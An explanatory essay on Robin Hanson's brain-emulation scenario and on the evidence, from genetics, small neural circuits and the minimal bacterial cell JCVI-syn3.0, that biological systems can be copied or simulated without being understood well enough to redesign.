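# Why brains are hard to redesign, and why an early era of poorly understood brain emulations is worth analysing

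## What a brain emulation is, and the argument in outline

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain. Engineers would build it from a scan of the brain's cells and their connections, and a good enough model would behave much as the original person does. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that people may learn to make emulations well before anyone can explain how a brain produces thought. The makers could then copy a mind, run it faster and give it a job, but they could do little to redesign it.

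Brains process signals with cells called neurons. A neuron has branching fibres, called dendrites, that receive signals, and a longer fibre, called the axon, that carries signals away. When a neuron receives enough input, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down the axon to junctions called synapses. There the pulse usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. Calum Chace, in *Surviving AI* (2015), puts the number of neurons in a human brain at around 85 billion, each with perhaps a thousand connections to others, which makes something like 85 trillion connections. A map of the neurons and their connections is called a connectome. An emulation also needs a description of what each cell does with the signals it receives,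 which a connectome leaves out.

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of brain emulations, Hanson (2016) defines an emulation, or "em", as an artificial device that closely mimics the pattern of signals in a particular human brain, and so has that person's mental habits and style. The opening chapter describes making one by scanning the brain, recording the features of its particular cells and their connections, and building a computer model that processes signals according to those features. Hanson considers an em good enough if its overall inputs and outputs are close to the original's, so that someone could talk with it and persuade it to do useful work. The neuroscientist Randal Koene uses a stricter definition in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), where emulation means running an exact copy of the mind's functions on another machine. The looser standard is the relevant one for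 an argument about economics, since an employer would mostly care whether the copy can do the job.

Both definitions leave open whether an emulation would have experiences. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) acknowledges that some people will doubt that it would, and notes that a working emulation would have to act as if it had feelings, because the original brain acts that way.

### Copying without understanding

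Many people play old Atari games on modern computers using an emulator, a program that makes the new machine carry out the old machine's instructions one at a time, with the same results. The programmer who writes the emulator has to know what each instruction does, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the program, but doesn't have to know anything about the games. James D. Miller uses this example to explain brain emulation in *Singularity Rising* (2012), and remarks that he could run a game without understanding why it has blue dots in it.

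The emulator's author has a shallow understanding of the game. They know enough about how the parts behave to copy the system, but they don't know how the parts combine to produce what the system can do. Someone with a deep understanding knows enough about how the parts combine to redesign the whole system.

The difference shows up when a player wants to change something. She can alter the game's stored numbers one by one, see what happens, and may eventually find the number that sets how many lives she gets. Raising it is a tweak, a small adjustment found by trial that leaves the game's organisation unchanged. If she wants to add a second player who cooperates with the first, trial and error will hardly help, because that change requires many alterations that fit together, and nearly every random set of alterations will crash the program. The game is opaque to her, in the sense that she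 knows its parts but doesn't understand how they work together well enough to predict the effect of most changes.

In a brain emulation, cell models would serve the same purpose as the Atari's list of instructions. A cell model is a rule for how one type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. In 1994, Hanson similarly described emulation as "porting" software to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the software's language can do without understanding the software itself.

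The comparison makes the task look easier than it is in one respect. Engineers designed the Atari's processor and documented its instructions. Neurons have no such documentation, so neuroscientists have to work out the rule for each type of cell by experiment, and they may not realise they have missed something important until the emulation malfunctions.

### The argument in five steps

The reasoning behind Hanson's scenario runs as follows.

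1. Biologists understand the molecular processes in living things better than they understand how those processes combine into useful functions.
2. Anyone who wants to make large and useful changes to the organisation of a brain needs to know how its processes combine.
3. Anyone who wants to emulate a brain needs, by way of understanding, only models of its cells.
4. So emulations could become mature (cheap, reliable and routine to make and run) while people still have only a shallow understanding of brains.
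5. That period, the early emulation era, is worth analysing before whatever comes after it.

Steps 2 and 3 are compatible because copying a brain and redesigning one require different knowledge. Like the Atari player, neuroscientists could know everything they need to build a working copy of a brain and still know almost none of what they would need to improve it.

The first four steps are empirical, and evidence could show any of them to be false. They differ considerably in how far they can be checked today. The fifth step is a recommendation about method.

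Step 1 compares what biologists now know about molecules and cells with what they know about higher levels. It requires neither complete knowledge of molecules and cells, which Hanson agrees is not yet good enough for emulation, nor total ignorance of the higher levels. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, Hanson says that explanation comes in degrees. People understand part of how muscle, bone, blood and skin work, and a great deal about the eyes and ears that exchange signals with the brain, and they have built working replacements for many of these. The gap between the levels is widest for the brain's own abilities. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which is sympathetic to emulation, says that scientists don't yet understand how the firing of neurons relates to personality or consciousness.

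Step 2 is only about changes that are both large and useful. No one has to understand a brain for a stroke to change it greatly, or for a cup of coffee to make a small useful change. But Hanson doubts that anyone could reorganise a brain and leave it better at something without knowing how it works. In 1994 he took some support for this from evolution, which has mostly left the brain's old complex systems alone and added new functions by wrapping new modules around them.

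The argument's weak point is modularity, the degree to which a system divides into parts that people can understand and change separately. If a brain is highly modular, an engineer could improve one part without understanding the rest, and step 2 would rule out much less. In the mailing-list thread *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) likened the brain to tangled old financial software whose source code is lost. His correspondent Rafal Smigrodzki objected that brains, unlike such software, are modular. Hanson replied that nobody knows them to be any more modular than typical programs, but neither writer had evidence that would settle the question.

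Step 3 is the boldest empirical claim, and nobody has tested it on anything like a human brain. Horgan asked why engineers should be able to emulate what scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that they need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but "we don't need to understand why that works at higher levels of organization." Step 3 is only about how much understanding emulation requires. Emulation would also require cheap computers and very detailed brain scans.

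In his 1994 essay, Hanson gives reasons to think that adequate models of small brain units exist. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite, so a small piece of brain has a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. Brain states are also stable under small disturbances, so a model with small errors needn't drift away from the original. Hanson acknowledges that this doesn't show how hard such models would be to find. He expects most early attempts to fail on details such as how hormones regulate emotion, and thinks an emulation with that sort of fault would probably go mad.

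A more basic doubt is whether evolution built brains in a way that suits this approach. According to Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems*, the physicist Richard Jones held in his review of the book that familiar design principles fail for brains. Hanson replied that brain scientists think those principles do apply. This appeal to expert opinion is weaker support than a working emulation of even a small animal would be.

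Step 4 is a forecast, and it doesn't follow logically from the other three steps. They show at most that emulation takes less understanding than redesign. Deep understanding might still come before emulation for some other reason, or come with it. Asimov Press argues for something close to the second possibility. It says researchers could use models of brains to test hypotheses quickly, and would come to understand brains by building them in software. An emulation would be convenient to experiment on, because a researcher could return it to exactly the same starting state and try again. So the forecast needs the further premise that understanding would take a while even with such tools. Hanson also needs directly designed artificial intelligence to arrive later than emulations, and in the book he assumes that it will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations appear.

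No experiment could refute step 5, because it depends on what people want to know and which scenarios are worth studying. Someone could accept all the earlier steps and still not care. Hanson reports in the book's *Finale* that some readers of his drafts reacted in roughly this way. They accepted his social analysis but cared mainly about the long-term future, and they didn't believe that studying this era was a good first step towards understanding later ones.

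### From "uploads" to *The Age of Em*

The idea of copying a brain into a machine predates Hanson's work. His book cites fiction by Arthur C. Clarke from 1956 and futurist writing from 1971 onwards. He complains that most people who took up the subject asked whether such a copy would be conscious, whether it would be the same person, or when the technology would arrive. He wanted to know what sort of society the copies would live in.

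His first answer was *If Uploads Come First*, which appeared in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. Hanson supposed that computers would match the brain's processing power before anyone could write software with human-level intelligence. He based this expectation on his nine years in artificial intelligence research, but admitted that many researchers in the field disagreed. In the meantime, scientists would learn to model small units of the brain, "such as synapses, brain cells, or clusters of cells". The result would be an "upload", software with human-level intelligence made by people who still did not understand the brain's larger organisation.

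The essay already treats poor understanding of the brain as the defining feature of the period. Hanson expected that limited understanding of biology would leave people with the same sorts of motives and abilities they have now, however much external equipment they added. He allowed for crude ways of modifying uploads, like the equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He named two developments that would end the upload era. One was human-level artificial intelligence at a competitive cost. The other was enough knowledge of the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging separate copies of a mind or splitting off parts of one. He found it particularly hard to predict what would happen after that point.

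Koene recalls coining "whole brain emulation" a few years later, in February or March 2000, on a mailing list about mind uploading, because "uploading" properly refers to the transfer of a mind and people were confusing the transfer with its result. Hanson had adopted the newer term by December 2008, when he contributed *Economics of Brain Emulation* (2008) to the proceedings of a London conference on engineering "tomorrow's people". His book *The Age of Em* came out in June 2016, and a revised paperback with four new sections and 18% more text followed in June 2018. He was still presenting the scenario in the Foresight Institute's workshop session *What If Cheap Emulations* (2023).

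Hanson makes opacity an explicit assumption in the "Complexity" section of the book's "Assumptions" chapter. In his summary of the chapter on the book's website, he writes that because complex brains remain poorly understood, nobody can usefully reorganise ems "beyond a limited set of tweaks". He ends the "Complexity" section with the same allowance, that any em "can be tweaked in a limited number of ways."

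"Limited" tweaks can still be numerous. In summarising his chapter on labour, Hanson describes what happens to wages once a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks are available. He excludes reorganisation, and much of the book depends on that exclusion. He predicts how emulations will behave by applying today's economics, psychology and sociology to them, which makes sense only if their minds stay close to human ones. He expects almost all of them to fall near the range of human variation, but he would have much less reason to expect this if engineers could rebuild a mind to order.

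## Why knowing the molecules does not reveal the function

*Understanding the Human Brain* (2011), a commentary on projects to list the brain's cells, connections and synaptic molecules, argues that such lists are necessary but will fall far short of understanding. If so, completing them will not by itself close the gap in step 1 of Hanson's argument, between knowledge of molecules and knowledge of function. The commentary compares the lists to Linnaeus's catalogue, which put the species in order without explaining why they were there. Biologists needed Darwin's theory and genetics to explain that.

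Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and decision-making, had earlier described the general difficulty in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system "complex" if it has many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Even someone who knows the properties of all the parts and the laws of their interaction has to work hard to infer what the whole will do. Simon thought this difficulty was practical rather than mystical, so estimating its size requires evidence about particular systems.

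### Genes with several effects

A Siamese cat has a pale body because of a mutation in the gene for tyrosinase, an enzyme that makes pigment. The same mutation sends some of the nerve fibres from the cat's eyes to the wrong side of its brain, which is why many Siamese cats have had crossed eyes. This is pleiotropy, one gene affecting many traits. A biochemist could know exactly how tyrosinase makes pigment and still have no reason to expect it to affect the wiring of the visual system. Pleiotropy also makes animals hard to change, because an alteration made for one purpose has other effects too.

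In epistasis, a gene's effect depends on which versions of other genes are present. In Labradors, one gene determines whether dark pigment is black or brown, and another determines whether the coat contains dark pigment. Dogs with two faulty copies of the second gene are yellow. Replacing the black version of the first gene with the brown version therefore changes the coat of a black dog but not of a yellow one. A researcher who studied only yellow Labradors would conclude that the first gene does not affect coat colour.

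A gene's effect may depend on which versions of other genes are present. If ten genes each come in two versions, any one of them can occur with 512 (2 to the power of 9) combinations of the others, and its effect could in principle differ in each. In practice most genes don't interact this strongly, but a researcher can't tell which ones do from the chemistry of a single gene.

### Backups and compensation

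Suppose a cell needs some function, and gene A and gene B can each provide it alone. A researcher deletes A and sees no change, because B still provides the function. She restores A, deletes B, and again sees no change. If she takes both results at face value, she will conclude that neither gene contributes to the function. But a cell that lacks both genes loses the function.

If the function instead requires both genes, deleting either one abolishes it, so each gene looks responsible for the whole function. If a complete loss scores 1 and no change scores 0, the single deletions add up to 0 when the genes back each other up and to 2 when both are required. Deleting both genes scores 1 in either case, so adding up the single deletions gives the wrong total both times, and only the double deletion reveals the error.

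Partial backups are common inside cells. *Complexity in Biological Signaling Systems* (Weng, Bhalla and Iyengar, 1999) lists them among the sources of complexity in cell signalling pathways, where many components come in several forms with partly overlapping functions. Partial overlap may be harder to detect than complete overlap, because removing a component might matter only under conditions that the researcher didn't test.

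Cells also adjust after damage. Neurons fire by letting charged atoms through ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) note that when researchers alter the activity of one channel gene, the cell may change the density of its other channels. In an experiment they cite, Jason MacLean and colleagues made lobster neurons produce extra copies of a potassium channel. The current through that channel rose substantially, but so did a current with the opposite effect, and the neurons' firing hardly changed.

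This kind of compensation makes deletion experiments harder to interpret. The researcher observes the cell after it has adjusted to losing the part, so the change they measure can be very different from what the part contributes in an intact cell.

### Many settings for the same rhythm

Degeneracy means that different combinations of parts produce the same function. Prinz and colleagues studied it in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls movements of a crustacean's stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order. Neuroscientists had already mapped the circuit's connections, so Prinz and colleagues could ask how precisely an animal has to set the circuit's synapse strengths and cell properties.

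They built a model with one pacemaker cell, which combined three real neurons, and two "follower" cells called LP and PY. They took five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons. This gave 150 combinations of cells. Seven synapses connected the cells. The three onto PY could each take six strengths and the other four could each take five, ranging from no connection to almost complete control of the receiving cell. That gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths, and 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and sorting them took several months on a cluster of computers.

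| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features of the rhythm also fall within the range found in 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed the stricter test had very little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength the researchers had tried. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded the third-lowest setting in only 0.1% of the successful circuits and is also weak in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also show two circuits that have almost indistinguishable rhythms, even though every displayed property of their cells and synapses differs at least threefold between the two.

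It was also often hard to explain the rhythm from the parts. Sometimes the synapse strengths gave a straightforward explanation of why the cells fired in the wrong order. But for many circuits Prinz and colleagues found no immediately obvious explanation, even though they had chosen every number in the model themselves. Circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when the cells differed.

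Degeneracy also makes averages unreliable. Suppose a circuit works only when its two settings multiply to 16. One animal has settings of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. Averaging them gives 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a circuit with the average settings wouldn't work. A researcher therefore can't safely build a model by measuring each part in different animals and combining the averages.

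The settings still matter. Almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, and Prinz and colleagues emphasise that a working circuit needs a well-balanced set of values. The simulation also shows which settings could work, and this range may be much broader than the one found in animals. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same identified neuron had severalfold differences in its channels from one animal to another, whereas the simulated synapses varied up to a hundredfold. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to challenge Prinz and colleagues' main conclusion. Real circuits must also respond properly to chemicals that change their rhythm, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could rule out many of the successful settings.

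A circuit can also be more sensitive to changes in some parts than in others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a follow-up that used a modified version of the model to make 100 circuits with different settings but similar outputs. In these circuits, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels.

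Whole organisms show degeneracy on a larger scale. According to *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology*, biologists comparing microbial genomes estimated that a living system needs about 300 to 500 functions, but a search found no gene that all those genomes share. Different microbes meet the same needs with different genes, so knowing the list of functions is not enough to identify the genes that perform them.

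### Counting the experiments

Since single deletions can mislead, a researcher might test combinations. A genome of 20,000 genes, roughly the number of protein-coding genes in a human, contains about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples. A laboratory that tested a million combinations a day would need 200 days for the pairs and about 3,650 years for the triples, and the results would cover only one type of cell under one set of conditions.

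The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a much more general argument of this sort in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012). He was responding to predictions that computers would soon simulate a human brain, and that people would therefore understand it and upload themselves. He objected that living systems have huge numbers of very different components, which interact over distances from nanometres to metres and over times from microseconds to years. To understand such a system completely, scientists would have to probe a large fraction of these interactions, by experiment or by computation.

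The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar describes Koch's calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch used the Bell number, Bₙ, which counts the ways to sort n different objects into groups. Three objects can go into a single group, into three separate groups, or into a pair and a single in three ways, so B₃ = 5. Each Bell number follows from the earlier ones by the rule

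Bₙ₊₁ = C(n,0)B₀ + C(n,1)B₁ + … + C(n,n)Bₙ,

where B₀ = 1 and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n. The sequence starts slowly and then grows extremely fast, with B₁₀ already at 115,975. The sending side of a typical synapse has about 1,000 kinds of protein, and Koch's figure for the neurons in the visual cortex was 2 million. He estimated that probing the interactions among 2 million components would take on the order of 10 million years.

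This estimate already allows for improving technology. If experimental capacity grows by a fixed factor r every year, the time needed is roughly log Bₙ ÷ log r. For n = 2 million, Bₙ has about 9.6 million digits, so the time needed is about 10 million years if capacity grows tenfold every year. That is far faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At the same tenfold rate, the 1,000 proteins of one synapse would take around 1,900 years. Even with steady exponential progress, the time needed grows faster than the number of components, because the logarithm of the Bell number does.

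Koch's arithmetic is correct, but the Bell number is a poor measure of how many experiments anyone needs. It counts the ways to sort all the parts into groups. Ten parts can be sorted in 115,975 ways, but they form only 1,013 groups of two or more that could interact, and most of those groups probably don't interact in any important way. Koch's conclusion also depends on the word "complete". Aircraft engineers redesign wings without testing every combination of rivets, since they know which combinations they can ignore. *On the Limitations of Biological Knowledge* (Dougherty and Shmulevich, 2012) distinguishes between limits set by the nature of scientific knowledge and limits set by present technology. Koch's calculation shows that exhaustive testing is infeasible with any foreseeable technology, but not how much biologists could learn from well-chosen tests.

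Koch suggested that researchers would have less work to do if the parts form modules, as the components of an electronic circuit do. They could study each module separately and then study how the modules interact. Ten parts in two modules of five have 52 sortings within each module and 2 between the modules, or 106 in total instead of 115,975. *Understanding complexity in neurodegenerative diseases* similarly argues that modular organisation makes the number of interactions in a human body large but not quite astronomical. Jogalekar doubts that modules will be easy to find in a brain. Nobody knows how to define them, and he points out that they might change from moment to moment.

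### Why biology may be simpler than the count suggests

Simon had a theoretical reason to expect something like modules. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, while Hora completes about nine in ten of his subassemblies. Simon calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

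Simon thought the same reasoning applies to evolution, even though evolution has no watchmaker. Complex forms should appear much sooner if they can build on stable intermediate forms, so the complex systems we find should mostly consist of subsystems within subsystems. He cautioned against taking the figure of 4,000 seriously as an estimate for biology.

Simon called the resulting systems nearly decomposable. In a fully decomposable system, the behaviour of the whole is just the sum of what the parts do independently (Understanding Society, *Complex systems*, 2011). In a nearly decomposable system, the parts affect one another, but interactions within each part are much denser and faster than those between parts, according to a passage by Mie Augier and Simon quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*. Someone studying one part over a short time can then mostly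 ignore the rest. In a related argument about cells, Hartwell, Hopfield and colleagues (1999) held in *From molecular to modular cell biology* that modules of many interacting molecules carry out functions such as transmitting signals, and that biologists might discover general principles for how such modules work.

Simon observed that in most biological systems the parts that interact strongly are close together, but he named nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions because they allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. Nobody can therefore identify a brain's modules just by looking at which cells are neighbours. *Evolutionary tinkering* raises a similar difficulty for organisms in general. The physical parts of an engineered machine correspond at least roughly to its functions, but in living things they often don't seem to. Pleiotropy is one reason, since a gene with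 several functions belongs to several functional modules at once. What people have noticed about complex systems may also be biased, because Simon thought, according to the reading notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, that those without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) used computer simulations to study when evolution produces modules. They evolved networks of logic gates, simple switches that combine yes-or-no signals, by making random changes and keeping the networks that best achieved a goal. In one set-up, a network received four inputs and had to detect whether the first two differed *and* the last two differed. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between this and a version with *or* in place of *and*. Both goals contain the same two smaller problems, so Kashtan and Alon called them modularly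 varying.

According to the summary in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, networks that evolved towards a constant goal usually weren't modular, and even one that started out modular soon gained connections that improved its performance and blurred its modules. Under modularly varying goals, the networks evolved a module for each smaller problem and quickly rewired the connections between modules whenever the goal changed. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later introduced a version simple enough to solve mathematically, which suggests how modules emerge and how such goals can speed up evolution.

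*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* notes that bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable ones. But the paper proposes a different cause, which is that modules benefit an organism when it has to gain a new pattern of gene activity while keeping its old ones. Whether modules evolve in a simulation also depends on its details. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks whose targets alternated over time showed no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters. The simulations establish that evolution can both produce and dissolve modules. Nobody has shown which one a brain's evolutionary history favoured, so the dispute over whether the brain is modular needs evidence from brains.

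A system could also be simple if its behaviour depended on only a few combinations of its many settings. The amount of a protein in a cell, for example, settles at the rate of production divided by the rate of breakdown. Doubling both rates leaves the amount unchanged, but doubling only the production rate doubles it, and doubling only the breakdown rate halves it. Physicists call a combination that matters a lot, like this ratio, "stiff", and one that matters little "sloppy".

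Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, looked for this pattern in 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms. They measured how much the simulated concentrations of molecules changed, on average, as they varied the settings. A small shift of size d along a combination of settings changes the behaviour by ½λd², where λ measures the stiffness of that combination. In all but one of the models, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest. The shift needed for a given change in behaviour is proportional to 1/√λ, so in those models the sloppiest combination could move more than 1,000 times as far as the stiffest one for the same change.

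One of the 17 models, by Kevin Brown and colleagues, describes how certain rat cells respond to growth factors. Brown's team fitted its 48 parameters together to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Even after fitting, the plausible range of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Brown's team could still use the model to predict precisely how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. This is good evidence against an extreme view of opacity, since the team predicted the effects of changes without knowing any of the parameters accurately.

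But the same research shows why starting from the parts is inefficient. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the stiff combinations typically mixed many parameters, and that no clear boundary separated the combinations that matter from those that don't. Modellers who measured the parameters one by one would need very precise and nearly complete measurements, because a single badly measured parameter often ruined the predictions. The successful predictions came from data on the whole system's behaviour.

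### How much opacity the evidence supports

These findings suggest that such systems are moderately opaque, though how opaque depends on what someone wants to do. Knowledge of the molecules alone is a poor guide to function. Researchers who also have a good model and plenty of data about the system's behaviour can predict the effects of some interventions quite well. Redesign is harder because it needs many changes, which may take the system far from the conditions that the data cover.

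The lobster circuit gives a rough sense of how much modularity matters. About one in 45 of the simulated circuits worked. An engineer who needs ten such circuits to work at once, and who chooses their settings at random, should expect to need about 450 attempts if she can test each circuit separately. If she can only observe whether all ten work together, she should expect to need about 3 × 10¹⁶. Hanson's claim that people can't usefully reorganise a brain without understanding it is plausible if brains are more like the second case, and much weaker if they are more like the first.

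The circuit also shows that research can make a system less opaque. By trying every combination, Prinz and colleagues learned that the synapse from LP to PY has to be weak and that the pacemaker largely sets the speed of the rhythm. They could try every combination because the model had only three cells. Adding one more cell with five versions, and two more synapses with five strengths each, would multiply the number of combinations by 125. Understanding a larger circuit therefore requires a better method than exhaustive search.

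Most of this evidence comes from genes, cells and small circuits, so it can only suggest what to expect of a brain. More direct evidence comes from a survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system, which Koch helped to lead and the Allen Institute describes in *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds*. More than 90% of the neurons in the visual cortex did not behave according to textbook principles, and the researchers could not yet explain how those neurons work.

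## What tests on simpler systems show: a minimal cell, a microchip and a worm

Neuroscientists have neither a full list of the visual cortex's parts nor an agreed account of how it works. Some simpler systems are much better documented. Biologists have cut a bacterium's genome to fewer than 500 genes and can list all of them. Engineers designed every part of an old computer chip, and neuroscientists have had a map of a worm's whole nervous system since 1986. If a list of parts were enough to reveal how a system works, it should have done so for these three systems.

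### Designing the smallest genome

In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium with a chemically synthesised genome. The bacterium, JCVI-syn1.0, had 901 genes, and its genome was copied almost exactly from *Mycoplasma mycoides*. The researchers then set out to remove every gene the cell could do without in the laboratory, hoping to make a cell simple enough that they could find out what each remaining gene does. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues reported the result in 2016 in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*.

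The researchers first designed a genome with 471 genes, relying mainly on what biologists already knew. They drew on the biochemical literature and on data from experiments in which they had disrupted the original genome at about 16,000 places. They divided the design into eight segments and tested each one in a cell that kept the original version of the other seven. Only one of the eight segments gave living cells, and those cells grew poorly.

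The designers had plenty of expertise. Members of the team had sequenced the genome of a related bacterium in 1995. They were also only removing genes, which ought to be easier than giving a cell a new ability.

The team then disrupted genes more systematically, using a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself into a genome more or less at random and usually breaks any gene it lands in. They grew about 80,000 colonies of bacteria, each from a cell with one insertion, and found insertions at about 30,000 different places. They then let the pooled cells multiply for more than 40 generations and looked for insertions again.

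Hutchison and colleagues checked the insertion sites twice because some cells survive a broken gene but grow slowly. A cell line that divides 10% less often than its neighbours divides 36 times while they divide 40 times, so it ends up with 16 (2⁴) times fewer descendants. By the second check, only about 14,000 of the insertion sites remained. The researchers sorted the genes into groups by comparing the two results.

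| Where insertions appeared | Classification | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever, even at first | Essential | 240 |
| At first, but rarely after 40 generations | Quasi-essential (the cell survives without the gene but grows less well) | 229 |
| Often, both times | Non-essential | 432 |

Hutchison and colleagues blame the failure of their first design on the quasi-essential genes, which their earlier data had not revealed. Disrupting one gene at a time also misses genes that back each other up, so they repeated the disruptions on each smaller genome before deciding what to remove next.

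After three more rounds of design, synthesis and testing, the team had a living cell with 473 genes, which they named JCVI-syn3.0. It has only two more genes than the failed design, so the biologists' estimate of how many genes a cell needs was roughly right, but they had misjudged which ones.

The team combined knowledge with trial and error throughout. The first design used some disruption data, and the later ones still used biological knowledge, such as rules for removing a gene without damaging the controls of its neighbours. But this knowledge wasn't sufficient on its own. The team succeeded because they could test their designs easily. They could synthesise a whole genome in less than three weeks, and a design had clearly failed if the cell died.

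The result partly supports step 2 of Hanson's argument, that large and useful changes require an understanding of how the parts combine. The team made a large change, removing nearly half of a cell's genes, without understanding all the genes that remained. The new cell is useful to biologists because it is simple, but it is worse at growing, taking about three hours to double in number compared with one hour for its parent.

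### Genes that the cell needs and nobody can explain

In 2016, 149 of the 473 genes in syn3.0 had no known specific function. Biologists could describe 84 of them in general terms and knew nothing about what the other 65 or so did, according to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026). For example, they might know that a gene makes a transporter, a protein that carries something across the cell's membrane, but not what it carries. The team had shown that the cell needs nearly all of these genes, but not why it needs them.

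Biologists have since worked out what many of these genes do. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, recommended looking for missing functions as an engineer might, by asking what jobs any cell has to get done and then looking for genes that could do them. Biologists have found candidate genes for jobs they had at first overlooked, such as neutralising the toxic by-products of chemical mistakes and clearing away damaged proteins.

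Other discoveries came from the cell's defects. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) describes how syn3.0 often grows into irregular filaments and bubbles. Researchers made a more regular version, syn3A, by putting some genes back, for a total of 493. According to JCVI's *Genes necessary for cell division in modern bacterial cells identified* (2021), this work identified five genes of previously unknown function that nearly all modern bacteria use in cell division.

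By April 2021, the number of unexplained genes had fallen to between 85 and 100, according to an estimate by John Glass of the Venter Institute in BioWorld's *Seven mostly unknown genes bring order to minimal genome cell division*. In August 2026, Mushegian and colleagues put the unexplained share at about 15% of the cell's 438 protein-coding genes. They used software to compare 56 proteins that still had no informative description with known proteins, by sequence and predicted shape. They found informative similarities for 16, leaving 40 without any. The 16 predictions still need experimental tests. The 2021 and 2026 figures use different definitions of "unexplained", so they only roughly measure the rate of progress.

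A protein's resemblance to a known one may not explain much about its function. One gene that the cell can't live without makes a protein that looks like a bacterial toxin, but all four positions that the toxin needs for its activity have changed. Nobody knows what the protein does for the cell.

Another gene resembles one for an antitoxin, which protects a cell from a toxin that the cell itself makes. The minimal cell grew less well when researchers disrupted this gene, even though the team had already removed the gene for the matching toxin. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that the protein has a second job. They also warn that disrupting one gene can interfere with its neighbours, so some genes may seem important only because of where they are.

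After ten years of work, researchers therefore understand one of the simplest known cells much better, but not fully. This counts against the idea that biological systems will always be opaque. It also suggests that fully explaining a cell can take a long time, even after researchers have identified every gene and can test the effect of removing each one.

### Simulating the minimal cell

Scientists have simulated the cell despite its unexplained genes. Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois and its collaborators published a whole-cell model of syn3A in 2022. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) uses the model to calculate how reaction rates and the amounts of molecules change over a complete cell cycle.

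A newer model also includes the cell's shape and the movement of its contents. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the cell as it grew, copied its chromosome and divided. The simulations reproduced several measured properties, including the cell's doubling time, the lifetime of its RNA messages and its number of ribosomes (the machines that build proteins). Chance events made every simulated cell different, so the researchers could also predict how much the two daughter cells would vary.

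The real cell cycle lasts about 105 minutes. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that one simulation took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times as long as the real cycle. Over repeated runs, the length of the simulated cycle came within two minutes of the real one on average.

This agreement is less impressive than a prediction made in advance would be, because the team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments and used microscope images of real cells to constrain the simulated cell's growth. They also averaged over the motions of individual molecules instead of calculating the movement of every atom. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a more detailed molecular model of syn3A, which contains 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. But its builders made the cell half its usual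 diameter to save computing time, and they could include only the types of small molecule for which they had suitable parameters.

The simulation also omits the effects of genes whose function is unknown. Modellers can simulate the cell making the proteins these genes encode, but not what the proteins do. If they deleted one of these genes, the simulated cell would presumably save a little energy and carry on, while the real cell might die. A simulation can therefore match a normal cell closely and still be wrong about an altered one. Anyone tweaking a brain emulation would face the same problem, because an emulation that closely matched the original person might still not respond to changes as a real brain would.

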